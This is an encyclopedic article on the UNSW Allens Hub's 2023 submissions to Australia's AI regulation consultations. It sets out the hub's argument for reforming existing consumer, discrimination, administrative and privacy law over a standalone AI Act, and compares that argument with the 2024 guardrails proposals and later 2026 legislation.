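# The UNSW Allens Hub's submissions to Australia's "Safe and responsible AI" consultations

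## The hub and the two government consultations

The UNSW Allens Hub for Technology, Law and Innovation ("the hub") is a group of scholars at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney who study how technology, law and society affect one another. In July 2023 it answered the Australian Government's call for views on regulating artificial intelligence. In its submission, *Supporting Responsible AI* (2023), the hub argued that the harms people associate with AI are rarely specific to one kind of technology, and that reforming existing law would deal with most of them better than rules for AI as a category. In September 2024 the government consulted the public on a far more specific plan, which proposed ten mandatory duties for high-risk AI, called guardrails, and three options for writing them into law. One option was a standalone AI Act, a new statute covering AI across the economy.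 On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory safeguards for AI companies and a new safety regulator (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026).

### Who wrote the 2023 submission

The hub is a partnership between Allens, a commercial law firm, and UNSW Law and Justice, the university's law faculty. It describes itself as independent. Its members do research and take part in law reform, working with judges, practising lawyers, government, industry and civil society. The submission gives no details of the hub's funding beyond naming the partnership.

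The hub wrote the submission with the UNSW Business School Regulatory Laboratory (RegLab), whose researchers study the problems that regulators and regulated firms face when business models change quickly. The Business School funds RegLab jointly with external partners, mainly Google, and the Commonwealth (Australia's federal government) adds some research funding.

That disclosure matters because Google develops general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can put to many different uses, and a general AI law would very likely place duties on it. Readers therefore have reason to scrutinise a partly Google-funded group's opposition to such a law. But Google seems unlikely to have wanted this document, because the same researchers also asked for a stricter Privacy Act and a right for individuals to bring their own proceedings under it. One of them, Lyria Bennett Moses, had published an article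 on the problems with technology as a "regulatory target" in 2013, ten years before the consultation.

Bennett Moses signed the submission with Katharine Kemp, Annabelle Lee, Kayleen Manwaring and Rob Nicholls. Manwaring, a senior research fellow at the hub, had worked on insurance contracts and the manipulation of consumers online, and Kemp had worked on companies' concealed data practices. The submission draws heavily on the work of both. The five offered it as their views as researchers and "not an institutional position", so it does not state the position of the university or the law firm. They referred the department to a separate submission from the UNSW AI Institute, with which they are affiliated, for some of the more technical issues.

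### The discussion paper and its twenty questions

The hub was responding to *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, a discussion paper that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released on 1 June 2023. Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, launched it together with a scientific report on generative AI. Husic said in his launch statement, the department's *Safe and responsible AI*, that Australia already had some safeguards and should now consider whether they were fit for purpose. *Mind the Gap* (2023), by the law firm Cornwalls, quotes the paper's stated focus on finding gaps in existing governance and possible additional mechanisms. The department had not yet settled on legislation and invited ideas for voluntary tools, enforceable rules, or both.

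The hub's submission is dated 26 July, the original deadline, which the department (2023) later extended to 4 August. The department received 510 submissions and published 448 of them, according to its *Published responses*. More than a fifth came from individuals. The department also counted 345 people at virtual town halls and over 200 at roundtables.

The department said it had based its definition of AI on those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), but the hub found noticeable differences. For example, the department's wording would leave out expert systems, which are programs that apply rules people have written in advance. The hub did not think this made the definition wrong, but it objected to using any definition of AI to decide what the law should regulate.

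The other nineteen questions ranged widely. RIMPA, a professional body for information managers, reprints all twenty under the department's six headings in *Supporting responsible AI*, its call for contributions.

| Heading | Questions | Subject | Hub's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 1 | Whether the paper's definitions are right | Answered |
| Potential gaps in approaches | 2–4 | Risks outside existing regulation, non-regulatory measures, coordination within government | Answered |
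| Responses suitable for Australia | 5 | Other countries' measures | Answered |
| Target areas | 6–11 | Public and private sectors, government's own use of AI, generic or technology-specific solutions, transparency, bans, public trust | Answered |
| Implications and infrastructure | 12–13 | Economic effects of bans, assurance of AI systems | No answer |
| Risk-based approaches | 14–20 | Whether to regulate by level of risk, and how | Answered 19 and 20 only |

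The hub said it had answered only questions within its collective expertise. That was reasonable, but the seven questions it did not answer matter for what came later.

Question 12 was about how bans on high-risk activities, such as social scoring or some uses of facial recognition, would affect Australia's technology sector and trade. Under question 10, the hub suggested contexts in which the government should prohibit or strongly restrict AI, but it offered no view on the economic effects of such bans. Question 13 was about whether AI would require changes to "conformity infrastructure", the arrangements for checking that products meet the required standards.

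Questions 14 to 18 dealt with risk-based regulation, in which duties grow heavier as the likely harm grows more serious. The department asked whether respondents supported this approach, what its benefits and limits were, and whether it suited some sectors or organisations better than others. It also asked for comment on the draft elements attached to the paper, and on how to fit the approach into existing processes such as privacy assessments. The hub skipped all five questions, but it largely took a risk-based approach for granted when answering questions 19 and 20, on general-purpose AI and on whether to make such an approach compulsory. So the hub was willing to work within risk-based regulation, but there is no sign that it endorsed the department's version.

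It also did not say where the line for high risk should fall. The department's 2023 draft described high risk mainly in terms of impacts that were "systemic, irreversible or perpetual", and gave two examples, surgical robots and self-driving cars. Other respondents challenged that draft directly. The digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, in *Safe and Responsible AI* (2023), complained that it had no category of "unacceptable risk" for practices the law should forbid.

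### The government's interim response

The Australian Government replied to the first consultation on 17 January 2024 in its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024). It agreed with part of what the hub had said, acknowledging that many of the risks of AI are not new. Respondents had identified at least ten existing legislative frameworks that might need updating or clarifying, and some had called for technology-neutral rules, which apply to a harm or a decision whatever technology is involved.

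The government also reported that industry groups tended to prefer strengthening existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws or a specific AI Act. By that account, the hub disagreed with much of academia. Another group outside industry, Electronic Frontiers Australia, had also told the department that technology-specific legislation was probably unnecessary.

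The government concluded that existing laws probably do not do enough to prevent harms from AI before they occur, and that in some high-risk settings the harm may be difficult or impossible to reverse. It therefore undertook to consider preventive ("ex ante") duties for organisations that develop or deploy AI in such settings, while leaving low-risk uses largely alone. It left open whether any such duties would be introduced by amending existing laws or through a new legislative framework. In the meantime, it promised a voluntary safety standard, work with industry on labelling AI-generated material, and an expert group to advise on further guardrails.

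### What the 2024 proposals paper would have required

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published its detailed plan in a proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), in the first week of September 2024, and released the voluntary standard the same week. Submissions closed on 4 October, as the lawyers Robinson and Dawson noted in *Responsible use of AI* (2024), and the department received over 300, according to its *Published responses* page for this second round. The hub's 2023 submission predates the proposals paper by more than a year, so it does not comment on the guardrails.

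The guardrails would place duties on developers and deployers of AI, but not on end users. A developer designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models and applications. A deployer supplies or uses an AI system to provide a product or service. One company can be both, and the department admitted that it was hard to say how much a deployer could alter a model before becoming a developer. It proposed to give each duty to whichever party had the information and control to carry it out. A firm that uses a model only through the developer's online interface, for instance, has little control over how the model works.

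An AI system could count as high-risk because of its use. The department preferred general principles to the fixed lists of uses that the European Union had adopted and Canada had proposed, though it invited views on both. An organisation assessing its own system would have to consider the risk of harm to:

- an individual's human rights, under Australian law and Australia's international obligations;
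- an individual's physical or mental health or safety;
- an individual's legal position, including through defamation or effects of similar significance;
- groups of people, or the collective rights of cultural groups;
- the wider economy, society, environment and rule of law.

A sixth principle concerns how severe and extensive those harms would be, including how many people the system might affect, how likely the harm is, and whether existing precautions work. In the department's examples, software that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would be high-risk, because it can shut people out of work and discriminate between groups. A system that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not be. Facial recognition could be high-risk or not, depending on whether it is used to unlock one's own phone or to decide who may receive an essential service. The department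 proposed to treat defence and national security uses separately, and it asked whether the law should ban some uses outright.

The department put general-purpose AI in a separate category. It reasoned that nobody can list in advance everything such a model might do, and that by the time a danger becomes foreseeable it may be too late to prevent it. It drew on a Canadian bill to define the category as any model that people can use or adapt for a variety of purposes, whether directly or as part of another system.

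It is unclear how many models this would cover, because the department described the category in two ways. In one passage it "relates only to advanced, highly-capable" models. In another, the government proposes to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models, and the definition has no capability threshold. The consultation questions left the test open, and respondents could suggest one based on the principles above, on advice from a scientific panel, or on a technical measure such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOPS, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

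The ten guardrails, in short form, would require an organisation to:

1. set up and publish an accountability process, with clear roles and a plan for complying;
2. run a risk management process;
3. protect its systems and manage the quality and origin of its data;
4. test models before release and monitor systems afterwards;
5. make sure that people can oversee the system and step in;
6. tell end users about AI-enabled decisions, interactions with AI and AI-generated content;
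7. give people whom the system affects a way to challenge its use or results;
8. share information about data, models and systems with others in the supply chain;
9. keep records that let third parties check compliance;
10. carry out a conformity assessment and certify that it has met the other guardrails.

Several of these would require more than the short form suggests. Under the eighth, developers would have to explain a system's capabilities, limits and risks to deployers, and deployers would have to report serious failures back to them. The ninth would oblige anyone training a large, state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous capabilities to disclose the training run to the government. The tenth, which comes closest to a licence, would require an organisation to have the assessment done before putting a high-risk system on the market, periodically afterwards, and after any change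 that significantly affected compliance. The department had not decided whether developers, third parties or public bodies would do the assessing. It asked only for "best efforts" on labelling, because techniques for marking AI-generated content were still immature.

### Three ways to make the guardrails law

The department's first option was to adapt existing laws one field at a time. Each agency would review the statutes it was responsible for and add any guardrails they lacked. Existing regulators would enforce the amended laws with the powers they already had, and could publish guidance for the businesses they supervised. The department compared this with the approach Rishi Sunak's government had taken in the United Kingdom.

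The second option was a framework law. Parliament would pass one statute containing common definitions, the test for high risk and the guardrails. Most of its provisions would become enforceable only once another law, such as one governing a particular industry, referred to them. Enforcement and penalties would again come from the existing regimes. Australia already has a statute of roughly this type, the Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014, which sets out standard monitoring, investigation and enforcement powers for other laws to use.

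The third option was the standalone AI Act. It would impose duties directly on developers and deployers, without requiring changes to other statutes. An independent AI regulator, either a new body or an existing one with a wider remit, would oversee those duties. The department took Canada's bill as its closer model and proposed that sector-specific laws prevail where they already met the Act's standard. It gave medical devices, which the Therapeutic Goods Administration already regulates, as its example of something the Act might exclude.

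Under all three options, the government planned to keep strengthening existing laws and clarifying how they apply to AI. The guardrails would apply in addition to privacy, consumer, copyright and administrative law, and complying with the guardrails would not exempt a company from those laws.

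## Why the hub opposed regulating AI as a category

The UNSW Allens Hub's case against an AI law starts with the definition of AI. The hub told the department that there is no single correct definition, because people define things for different purposes. A university can define AI one way to describe a course even if lawmakers define it another way, but a definition in a statute helps determine who has to obey the law. The hub therefore argued that lawmakers should first ask whether a particular kind of system brings particular risks, and only then how to describe it.

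The hub claimed that these harms are rarely specific to one kind of technology. If so, rules that cover only AI will miss some of the same harms when other technologies cause them. The hub concluded that a framework limited to AI would fail to deal with problems Australians already had, and would be fragile because technology would keep changing after Parliament had settled the wording. It wanted the government to ask how to make its laws work properly, "including in contexts involving AI".

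Those conclusions are separate. Careful drafting might produce a definition that lasts for decades, and it could still leave out half of the problem.

### Robodebt and other harms without AI

The discussion paper defined AI as an engineered system that produces outputs such as forecasts or decisions without explicit programming, meaning that nobody has written out the rules it follows. The hub's main counterexample was Robodebt, a scheme the Australian Government ran from 2015 to recover supposed social security overpayments.

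Robodebt compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. If the two did not match and the person did not supply payslips or other proof, software spread the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result. For example, a person might earn $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the second half. Averaging gives an income of $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which the person truthfully reported earning nothing. The agency could then demand repayment of benefits the person had been entitled to. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported on the scheme on 7 July 2023, less than three weeks before the date of the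 hub's submission.

Robodebt did not require machine learning. People wrote the averaging rule, and the software applied it. The hub used Robodebt as an example of both unaccountable decisions and errors repeated on a large scale, but a law built on the department's definition would not have covered it.

Discrimination does not require an engineered system. Organisations have used ordinary statistics, or plain stereotypes, to justify decisions that disadvantage some groups more than others. Expert systems, which the department's definition also left out, can give false answers if someone programs them badly, just as ChatGPT can. The hub made the same argument about the discussion paper's other concerns. People faked photographs before deepfakes existed, and they can write disinformation without AI. Anyone buying a complex system needs to know something about how it works, yet most suppliers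 prefer to keep this confidential. A person who asks whether AI made a decision about them probably wants to know about simpler kinds of automation too.

Robodebt is a strong example because the harm was severe and AI played no part in it. The comparison between deepfakes and old fake photographs is weaker, since a harm can exist without AI and still become far more common because of it. The hub conceded that AI can speed up the production of disinformation and help to target it. Elsewhere in the submission, it wrote that machine learning greatly enhances companies' ability to manipulate consumers. Lawmakers might reasonably respond when AI makes existing harms more common.

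The hub also worked from the discussion paper's list of concerns, and none of the hub's examples is a danger that only a very capable model could pose. In *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, Currie, Leimeister and colleagues (2025) argue that AI's opacity, autonomy and systemic risks require rules specific to the technology. The hub's examples cover opacity fairly well but hardly address autonomy.

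The hub softened its claim within a month. In July it wrote that reforming existing law would better address "most" of the problems the department had identified, and that none of them matched the department's definition of AI. In August, the UNSW Allens Hub's *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a submission to the Parliament of South Australia, changed "most" to "many" and described only "some" of the problems as not depending on AI. The same five researchers kept the softer wording in October in the UNSW Allens Hub's *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023).

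### Two insurers with the same bias

In a hypothetical example, two companies sell car insurance. An analyst at the first runs a regression, a standard statistical method, on past claims and turns the results into a fixed table of prices. The second company trains a machine-learning model on the same claims and uses it to set each price. Neither company asks about ethnicity, but both use postcodes, and both charge customers from one migrant community $200 a year more than their risk justifies.

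Parliament then orders every company that prices with AI to test for this kind of bias. The second insurer has to run the test, but the first does not, because its software only looks up prices in a table. The first insurer's customers go on paying the extra $200. The second insurer could also avoid the test by going back to a table.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that rules based on technical criteria miss systems that reach the same result by other methods, and that companies may switch methods to escape them. In one real complaint about insurance pricing, a speaker quoted by Swissinfo said that young men in Switzerland without a typically Swiss surname end up paying higher premiums. The method the insurer used makes little difference to a customer in that position.

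### When the law should name a technology

The hub accepted some technology-specific rules and gave the ban on human reproductive cloning as an example of a good one. Australia could not sensibly prohibit the existence of human clones, because identical twins are clones of each other. The ethical concern was about particular techniques for producing clones, so Parliament had to define those techniques in order to ban them.

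In answer to question 8, the hub gave two cases where the same is true of AI: the use of biometrics, such as facial recognition, for mass identification, and automated weapons that make "kill" decisions. Both are narrow uses, and a law could describe either without defining AI in general. The hub's answer on transparency contains another exception that it did not list there. It wanted people to have a right to know when they are dealing with a machine, and AI-generated images to be labelled. This fits the hub's own test, because the deception in such cases is about whether a machine is involved.

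For other problems, the hub preferred statutes that state a general principle. Regulations or official guidance could then explain how the principle applies to a particular technology, and guidance could name an international standard that a company may follow to comply with the law. So the hub expected a good deal of AI-specific detail, but mostly in regulations and guidance rather than in statutes.

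*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, defends legal restraint on the grounds that technological forecasts are unreliable and early legislation has hidden drawbacks, including regulatory capture. The hub also distrusted statutes aimed at a technology, but it wanted Parliament to act by amending several existing laws on privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and government decisions.

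### Bennett Moses and the 2022 submission

Much of this thinking comes from the hub's director, Lyria Bennett Moses. Her UNSW profile lists the problems of treating technology as an object of regulation among her research interests. Twenty years before the consultation, she made a related point in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003), noting that killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly invented device. Most technological developments, she wrote, do not require the law to catch up. *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) returns to the cases that do cause legal problems.

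For a fuller analysis of technology-specific regulation, the hub's 2023 submission refers readers to Lyria Bennett Moses's 2013 article on regulatory targets and her chapter "Regulating in the Face of Socio-Technical Change" in a 2017 Oxford handbook. "Socio-technical change" means change in both technology and what people do with it. *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (2021) takes a similar approach to AI and recommends that policymakers look at how, when and why uses of AI bring about such change.

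The hub had already applied these ideas to AI in April 2022, in its *Submission on Positioning Australia as a Leader in Digital Economy Regulation*, which responded to a Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet paper on AI and automated decisions. Only Bennett Moses signed both that submission and the one from July 2023. RegLab, which Google partly funds, does not appear in the 2022 submission, which makes Google's money a less likely explanation for the hub's opposition to AI-specific law.

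The 2022 submission is also more careful about what "technology-neutral" means. It treats neutrality as fitting a law's words to its goals, and uses cars to show why this is difficult. A law that requires particular safety devices will go out of date, while one that only requires cars to be "safe" is too vague to be effective. Even a compromise, such as requiring a car to stop within a set time, works against a car that uses AI to spot hazards earlier and so can safely take longer to stop. According to the hub, technical standards are different because their purpose is to apply general principles to a specific technology.

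One article of the European Union's draft AI Act would have prohibited AI systems that use subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour in harmful ways. The hub printed the words limiting the ban to AI in red and said it could see no justification for them, since if the manipulation is wrong, it is also wrong without AI. The hub thought the ban was limited to AI because the European Commission had been asked to draft a regulation of "AI".

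Other scholars have reached similar conclusions. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) found that existing definitions of AI did not meet the most important requirements for a legal definition, and advised policymakers to define the scope of their rules by the risks they want to reduce. But Schuett would allow a rule to name a technical approach, such as reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and reward), if that approach is a main cause of the risk. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) discusses the work of Maas, who doubts the value of banning AI techniques, partly because they do not correspond closely to identifiable harms, and would focus on what systems can do. Both proposals leave more room for rules about AI itself than the hub's does.

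### The Swiss alternative

When asked about measures in other countries, the hub recommended "some of the thinking in Switzerland" over the EU's approach. It quoted a position paper that says the challenges of algorithmic systems are not unique to them, and that Switzerland should adapt existing laws selectively instead of passing a general "AI law".

The hub listed "the advantages of the Swiss over the EU approach" among its main points. It was referring to *A Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 position paper from the University of Zurich's Digital Society Initiative, though the wording could be mistaken for a reference to Swiss government policy. The hub's link leads to AlgorithmWatch Switzerland's page for the paper, but AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decision-making, supplied only two of the 16 authors, Anna Mätzener and Matthias Spielkamp. They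 wrote it with academics from several disciplines at an August 2021 workshop funded by a University of Zurich programme. Three federal officials took part in the workshop but are not among the authors.

The Swiss paper used the term "algorithmic systems" instead of AI, to include other technologies that have the same effects. It recommended that discrimination law apply whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Swiss law mostly prohibited discrimination only by the state, so the paper suggested a general equal treatment law that would also bind private companies. Once a person showed initial evidence of discrimination, the company would have to prove that it had not relied on a protected characteristic.

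This is close to the hub's position, but the Swiss authors also proposed labels for algorithmic systems and suggested a public register of those the government uses. They accepted technology-specific rules in some sectors, such as medical devices and vehicles, and raised the possibility of new approval procedures for risky products. They asked for less on privacy than the hub did because they thought existing Swiss data protection law was in principle adequate. The passage the hub quoted gives little idea of how many new duties the rest of the paper considers.

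The Swiss government has since chosen a similar course. The Federal Council, the country's executive, received the Federal Office of Communications' *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025) in February 2025. According to Mondaq's *Switzerland Sets Its Course on AI Legislation*, the council chose targeted, technology-neutral changes to existing laws over a general law like the EU's AI Act. The position paper may have had some influence on this decision, but the decision alone does not show that it did.

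Choosing to adapt existing laws also does not mean that the work is done. After the EU adopted its AI Act, Swissinfo reported that Nadja Braun Binder, a law professor in Basel and one of the paper's authors, saw obvious gaps in Swiss law on discrimination by AI tools. The hub's approach carries a similar risk, because if Parliament rejects a general AI law and is then slow to adapt existing ones, people may not be protected by either.

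### Could a better AI law avoid these problems?

A law could avoid the hub's objection by defining AI broadly enough to include simple programs. The European Commission's first draft of the EU Act came close in 2021, when it counted expert systems and statistical methods as AI. A law with that scope might have covered both insurers. The final Act is narrower. It applies to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes those that only follow rules written by people. Robodebt would probably fall outside it. Even so, *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) calls the final definition future-proof and technology-neutral, on the grounds that it describes what systems can do and not how they work. In Switzerland, Digitale Gesellschaft's *Positionpaper ADMS 2.0* (2025) proposes a technology-neutral legal framework covering both AI and automated decision-making.

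The hub's submissions offer a partial answer. No definition of a system that Parliament adopts, however broad, will cover a manager who rejects job applicants because of a stereotype, and the hub wanted discrimination law to deal with that case too. Its argument about obsolescence helps less. In 2022 the hub wrote that "many" definitions of AI suggest a particular technological framing, but a definition that covered almost any computer program would be unlikely to date quickly.

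The hub itself wanted a broad category for some purposes. It proposed requirements for government decisions that would apply whenever the law treats a computer's output as an official's decision, whether or not the computer uses AI. The hub did not explain in its 2022 and 2023 submissions why Parliament should not put a broad category like this into a single statute. It did not make the obvious argument that such a statute would burden a huge number of harmless programs.

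Lawmakers could reduce that burden by defining AI loosely and imposing serious duties only on risky uses. The EU Act does this with four levels of risk, and the Australian Government's 2024 proposals took a similar approach to high-risk settings. The hub wrote in 2022 that requiring risk assessments for high-risk activities is easy to justify, but requiring them only when those activities involve AI is not. In August 2023 it acknowledged that the EU Act "undoubtedly has merits", but still criticised it for defining a technology and then regulating it. Risk levels would spare harmless AI systems but would not help the first insurer's customers.

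That reply shows that an AI-only duty is incomplete, but not that it is worse than no duty. The second insurer's customers are better off with the test, at least until the company changes its method, and Parliament could extend the test to the first insurer later. The hub did not estimate how long reforming four or more fields of law would take, or say what should protect people in the meantime. Its answer on large language models deals mainly with choosing a model, assessing its risks and adapting it for a particular purpose. It does not identify an existing law that could require a model's developer to prevent harm before anyone has decided what to use the model for.

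## The reforms and risk controls the hub proposed

Instead of an AI law, the UNSW Allens Hub wanted Parliament to amend laws on consumer protection, discrimination, government decisions and privacy. It offered these as examples and said a complete list would require a full audit of Australian law. In October 2023 it added intellectual property, but asked only for consultation on that subject. Parliament passed a ban on unfair trading practices in July 2026, and in August the government published a draft Bill with versions of three of the hub's six privacy amendments.

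The hub also proposed several controls on AI itself, which are harder to reconcile with its case against AI-specific law.

### Consumer law: unfair but not misleading

The Australian Consumer Law prohibits misleading or deceptive conduct, but the hub was concerned about businesses that take advantage of customers without telling them anything false. For example, a website might describe its subscription accurately but make customers click through eight screens to cancel, so many give up and keep paying. Designs like this are called dark patterns.

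The hub's broader term was "digital consumer manipulation", which Kayleen Manwaring had defined in her doctoral thesis. It means using personal data and behavioural research to exploit people's biases, emotions or vulnerabilities for profit. Machine learning helps companies predict when a person is most likely to give in, test many versions of a web page quickly, and show each small group of customers the version that works best on them.

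One of the hub's examples was "margin optimisation" in insurance, where a firm adjusts the profit it aims to make on each customer. A model might use the time someone spends reading the terms, or the websites they visited beforehand, to infer that they are unlikely to switch insurers. The hub cited British and European regulators' reports as evidence that some overseas insurers consider customers' willingness to pay when setting prices.

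In July 2023 the hub only noted that Australia had no prohibition on unfair trading. By October it was asking for one, with both general and specific provisions. According to the Parliamentary Library's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026* (2026), the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) had already been pointing out this gap since its 2017–19 inquiry into digital platforms, and the Treasury began consulting on it in August 2023.

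The ban became law through the Australian Parliament's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Act 2026* (2026) and will take effect on 1 July 2027. The Australian Treasury's *Unfair trading tricks and traps to be banned* (2026) credits the ACCC and the state and territory consumer ministers with helping to shape the reform but does not mention the hub.

Parliament passed the Bill without amendment, according to Mallesons' *New ACL obligations* (2026), so the Parliamentary Library's description of its main test still holds. A business breaks the general prohibition if:

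- it manipulates a consumer, or unreasonably distorts the environment in which the consumer makes a decision; and
- this causes the consumer detriment, or is likely to.

Detriment can include wasted time, so the eight-screen cancellation process would probably fail the test. Separate provisions cover subscriptions and hidden fees. The general prohibition applies online and offline, whether or not a business uses AI, so it is the kind of technology-neutral rule the hub favoured.

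However, the Australian Industry Group, which represents employers, complained that general rules would leave businesses unsure which common marketing practices counted as manipulation. The government has given the ACCC money to publish guidance, which may help. Consumer groups thought the rules were not general enough and wanted a plain statement that businesses must not engage in unfair practices.

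The new Act also leaves out the hub's insurance example. The consumer advocates Robin Brown and Allan Asher point out in Pearls and Irritations' *Finally a ban on unfair trading* that the Act does not cover financial services, which have their own consumer protection statute. The Act does not require companies to disclose that they personalise prices, either. The Australian Treasury says the government is exploring how to align protections in financial services.

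### Discrimination law: the missing duty to test

Discrimination law covers both direct discrimination, which is treating someone worse because of a protected attribute such as sex or race, and indirect discrimination, which is imposing a condition that disadvantages people with that attribute. The hub argued that the rules against both work badly when a company relies on predictions from data, because lawmakers wrote them with human prejudice in mind.

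If a company deletes applicants' sex from its records of past hiring decisions and then trains software on them, the software may still mark down people who have taken career breaks, and so shortlist fewer women. The company would have a good defence against a claim of direct discrimination, since the software never had information about anyone's sex. Deleting that information also makes the problem harder to find, because nobody can compare results for men and women without knowing each applicant's sex.

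A rejected applicant could claim indirect discrimination, but she might struggle to identify a "requirement or condition" in a model that weighs many variables. Even if she could, the law allows conditions that are reasonable in the circumstances. The hub thought a company might well meet this test by showing that the software was generally useful for filtering applications, but it cited no case in which a court had accepted that argument.

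In October the hub said the main problem was that organisations had no duty to test opaque systems. It wanted discrimination law to set out when organisations must test for unequal results, and to give them less reason to delete the data they need for testing. The duty would apply to ordinary statistics as well as machine learning. The hub suggested that search engines and generative AI might also need testing, so that people looking for pictures of professionals do not see only white men.

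A company testing for racial bias needs to know people's race, but privacy law generally requires consent to collect that information. The hub did not explain how companies should get it.

### Administrative law: when a computer's output is an official's decision

Many Australian statutes let an official arrange for a computer program to make decisions, and treat the program's output as the official's own decision. Section 7C of the Therapeutic Goods Act 1989, for example, covers any decision the department's Secretary may make under that Act. The UNSW Allens Hub listed 17 Acts and one set of regulations with this kind of provision, on subjects from migration to veterans' benefits.

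The hub considered these provisions far too simple. Some refer to certifying that a system is "functioning correctly", which is a poor test for a system tuned to reach a certain rate of accuracy. Suppose a department asks for 95% accuracy and the system achieves exactly that over 10,000 decisions, getting 500 wrong. If "correctly" means that the system meets its specification, an official can certify it, but the certificate doesn't help the people affected by those 500 errors. If it means that every decision is right, almost any AI system would fail.

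The hub wanted the law to distinguish between a program that does not meet its specification and one that makes mistakes. It proposed that statutes require enough testing, a degree of transparency, and explanations comparable to the reasons officials already have to give. People would have a way to contest decisions, and purchasing rules would stop departments from agreeing to keep crucial details of the systems confidential. These duties would cover simpler software as well as AI.

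The hub did not say what error rate would be acceptable, or whether a system should have to outperform the officials it replaces, who also make mistakes. It supported an older proposal for the Australian Law Reform Commission to review this field. The 2026 unfair trading Act and the draft privacy Bill do not contain the hub's proposed changes to administrative or discrimination law.

### Privacy law: six amendments, three in draft

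The hub was most specific about privacy. The table compares the six amendments it proposed to the Privacy Act 1988 with the Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026* (2026), an exposure draft that the government released on 31 August 2026.

| What the hub asked for | What the draft Bill does |
|---|---|
| A wider definition of "personal information" | Covers information that "relates to" a person, including someone a company can single out without knowing their name |
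| A "fair and reasonable" test for handling personal information, in addition to consent | Introduces the test, but removes some requirements for consent |
| Coverage of small businesses | Keeps the general exemption |
| Consent that is voluntary, informed, current, specific and unambiguous, through clear action | Adopts the five adjectives, but consent may still be implied |
| A right for individuals to bring their own proceedings | Not included |
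| A privacy impact assessment before any high-risk activity | No part of the Bill deals with this |

The hub linked the first amendment to attacks on machine-learning models. In a membership inference attack, an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. In a model inversion attack, the attacker uses the model to reconstruct information about the people in that data. The hub thought a clearer definition would help make organisations guard against both.

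The draft's fair and reasonable test would require an organisation to consider seven factors, including what a reasonable person would expect, whether less information would be enough, and whether the risk of harm is proportionate to the benefits. The hub wanted this test because people can rarely understand what companies do with their data, and because companies design the choices they offer people.

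The hub asked for the fair and reasonable test in addition to consent. The Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Reform* (2026), the consultation paper for the Bill, explains that the Bill would remove the express requirement to get consent for unexpected or unrelated new uses of personal information. A company that wanted to train a model on old customer records would instead have to judge whether this was fair and reasonable. Organisations could also collect sensitive information from publicly available documents, including social media posts, without consent if the collection passed the same test.

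The draft is stricter about inferences. In the department's example, a company infers someone's religion from their halal meal order and sends them marketing about a festival. The law would treat the company as having collected sensitive information, which generally requires consent.

The hub also wanted to stop companies from making a service conditional on consent to additional uses of data. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland promised consent without "take-it-or-leave-it conditions" in *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (Attorney-General's Department, 2026). The consultation paper accepts, however, that consent may still be voluntary when a person has to give it to use particular features of a service.

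In September 2023 the government had indicated it would probably make changes similar to all six. Squire Patton Boggs' *Privacy reset on a deadline* (2026) notes that the draft neither changes the small business exemption, which generally covers firms with an annual turnover below $3 million, nor gives individuals a direct right of action. The law firm expects that the government won't be willing to go further than the draft. Consultation closed on 18 September, and the Attorney-General's Department described the Bill as "subject to further consideration by government".

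Parliament had already passed a smaller set of privacy changes in 2024. One requires organisations to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information and decisions are involved when they use automated decision-making that could significantly affect people. That duty takes effect on 10 December 2026, according to MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision making* (2026).

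The hub had criticised this idea in 2023, partly because such duties often apply only to AI or to fully automated systems. Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* explains that the new duty is not limited to generative AI or fully automated decisions, so it largely avoids that objection. The hub's other objection still applies, because a notice in a privacy policy does not make a decision fair or give anyone a way to challenge it.

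Adam Ford notes in *Australia publishes initial proposals for second wave of Privacy Act reforms* that the 2024 changes also gave individuals a right to sue for serious invasions of privacy. The hub, however, had asked for a right to enforce the Privacy Act itself.

### Transparency, model cards and the "model user"

The hub opposed uniform transparency rules because people need to know different things in different situations. The driver of an automated car does not need an explanation each time the car steers slightly left, but does want to know that someone has tested it and found it safe. A dating site can keep its matching method secret, since customers who dislike the results can leave. But when a government system makes decisions about people, the public should be able to find out the system's logic, the quality of its training data, its test results and the assumptions behind it.

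The dating site is an easy case. The hub reasoned that private firms are accountable to the market, but customers cannot easily punish a practice they do not know about, and the hub's own section on insurance described companies that conceal how they use data.

For government purchasing, the hub recommended model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues had described in a 2019 paper. A model card is a document that explains a machine-learning model to human readers. It usually gives:

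- the model's name and version;
- the type of model, such as a neural network or decision tree;
- what goes into it and what comes out;
- the data its developers trained it on;
- how they evaluated it;
- its known limitations and biases.

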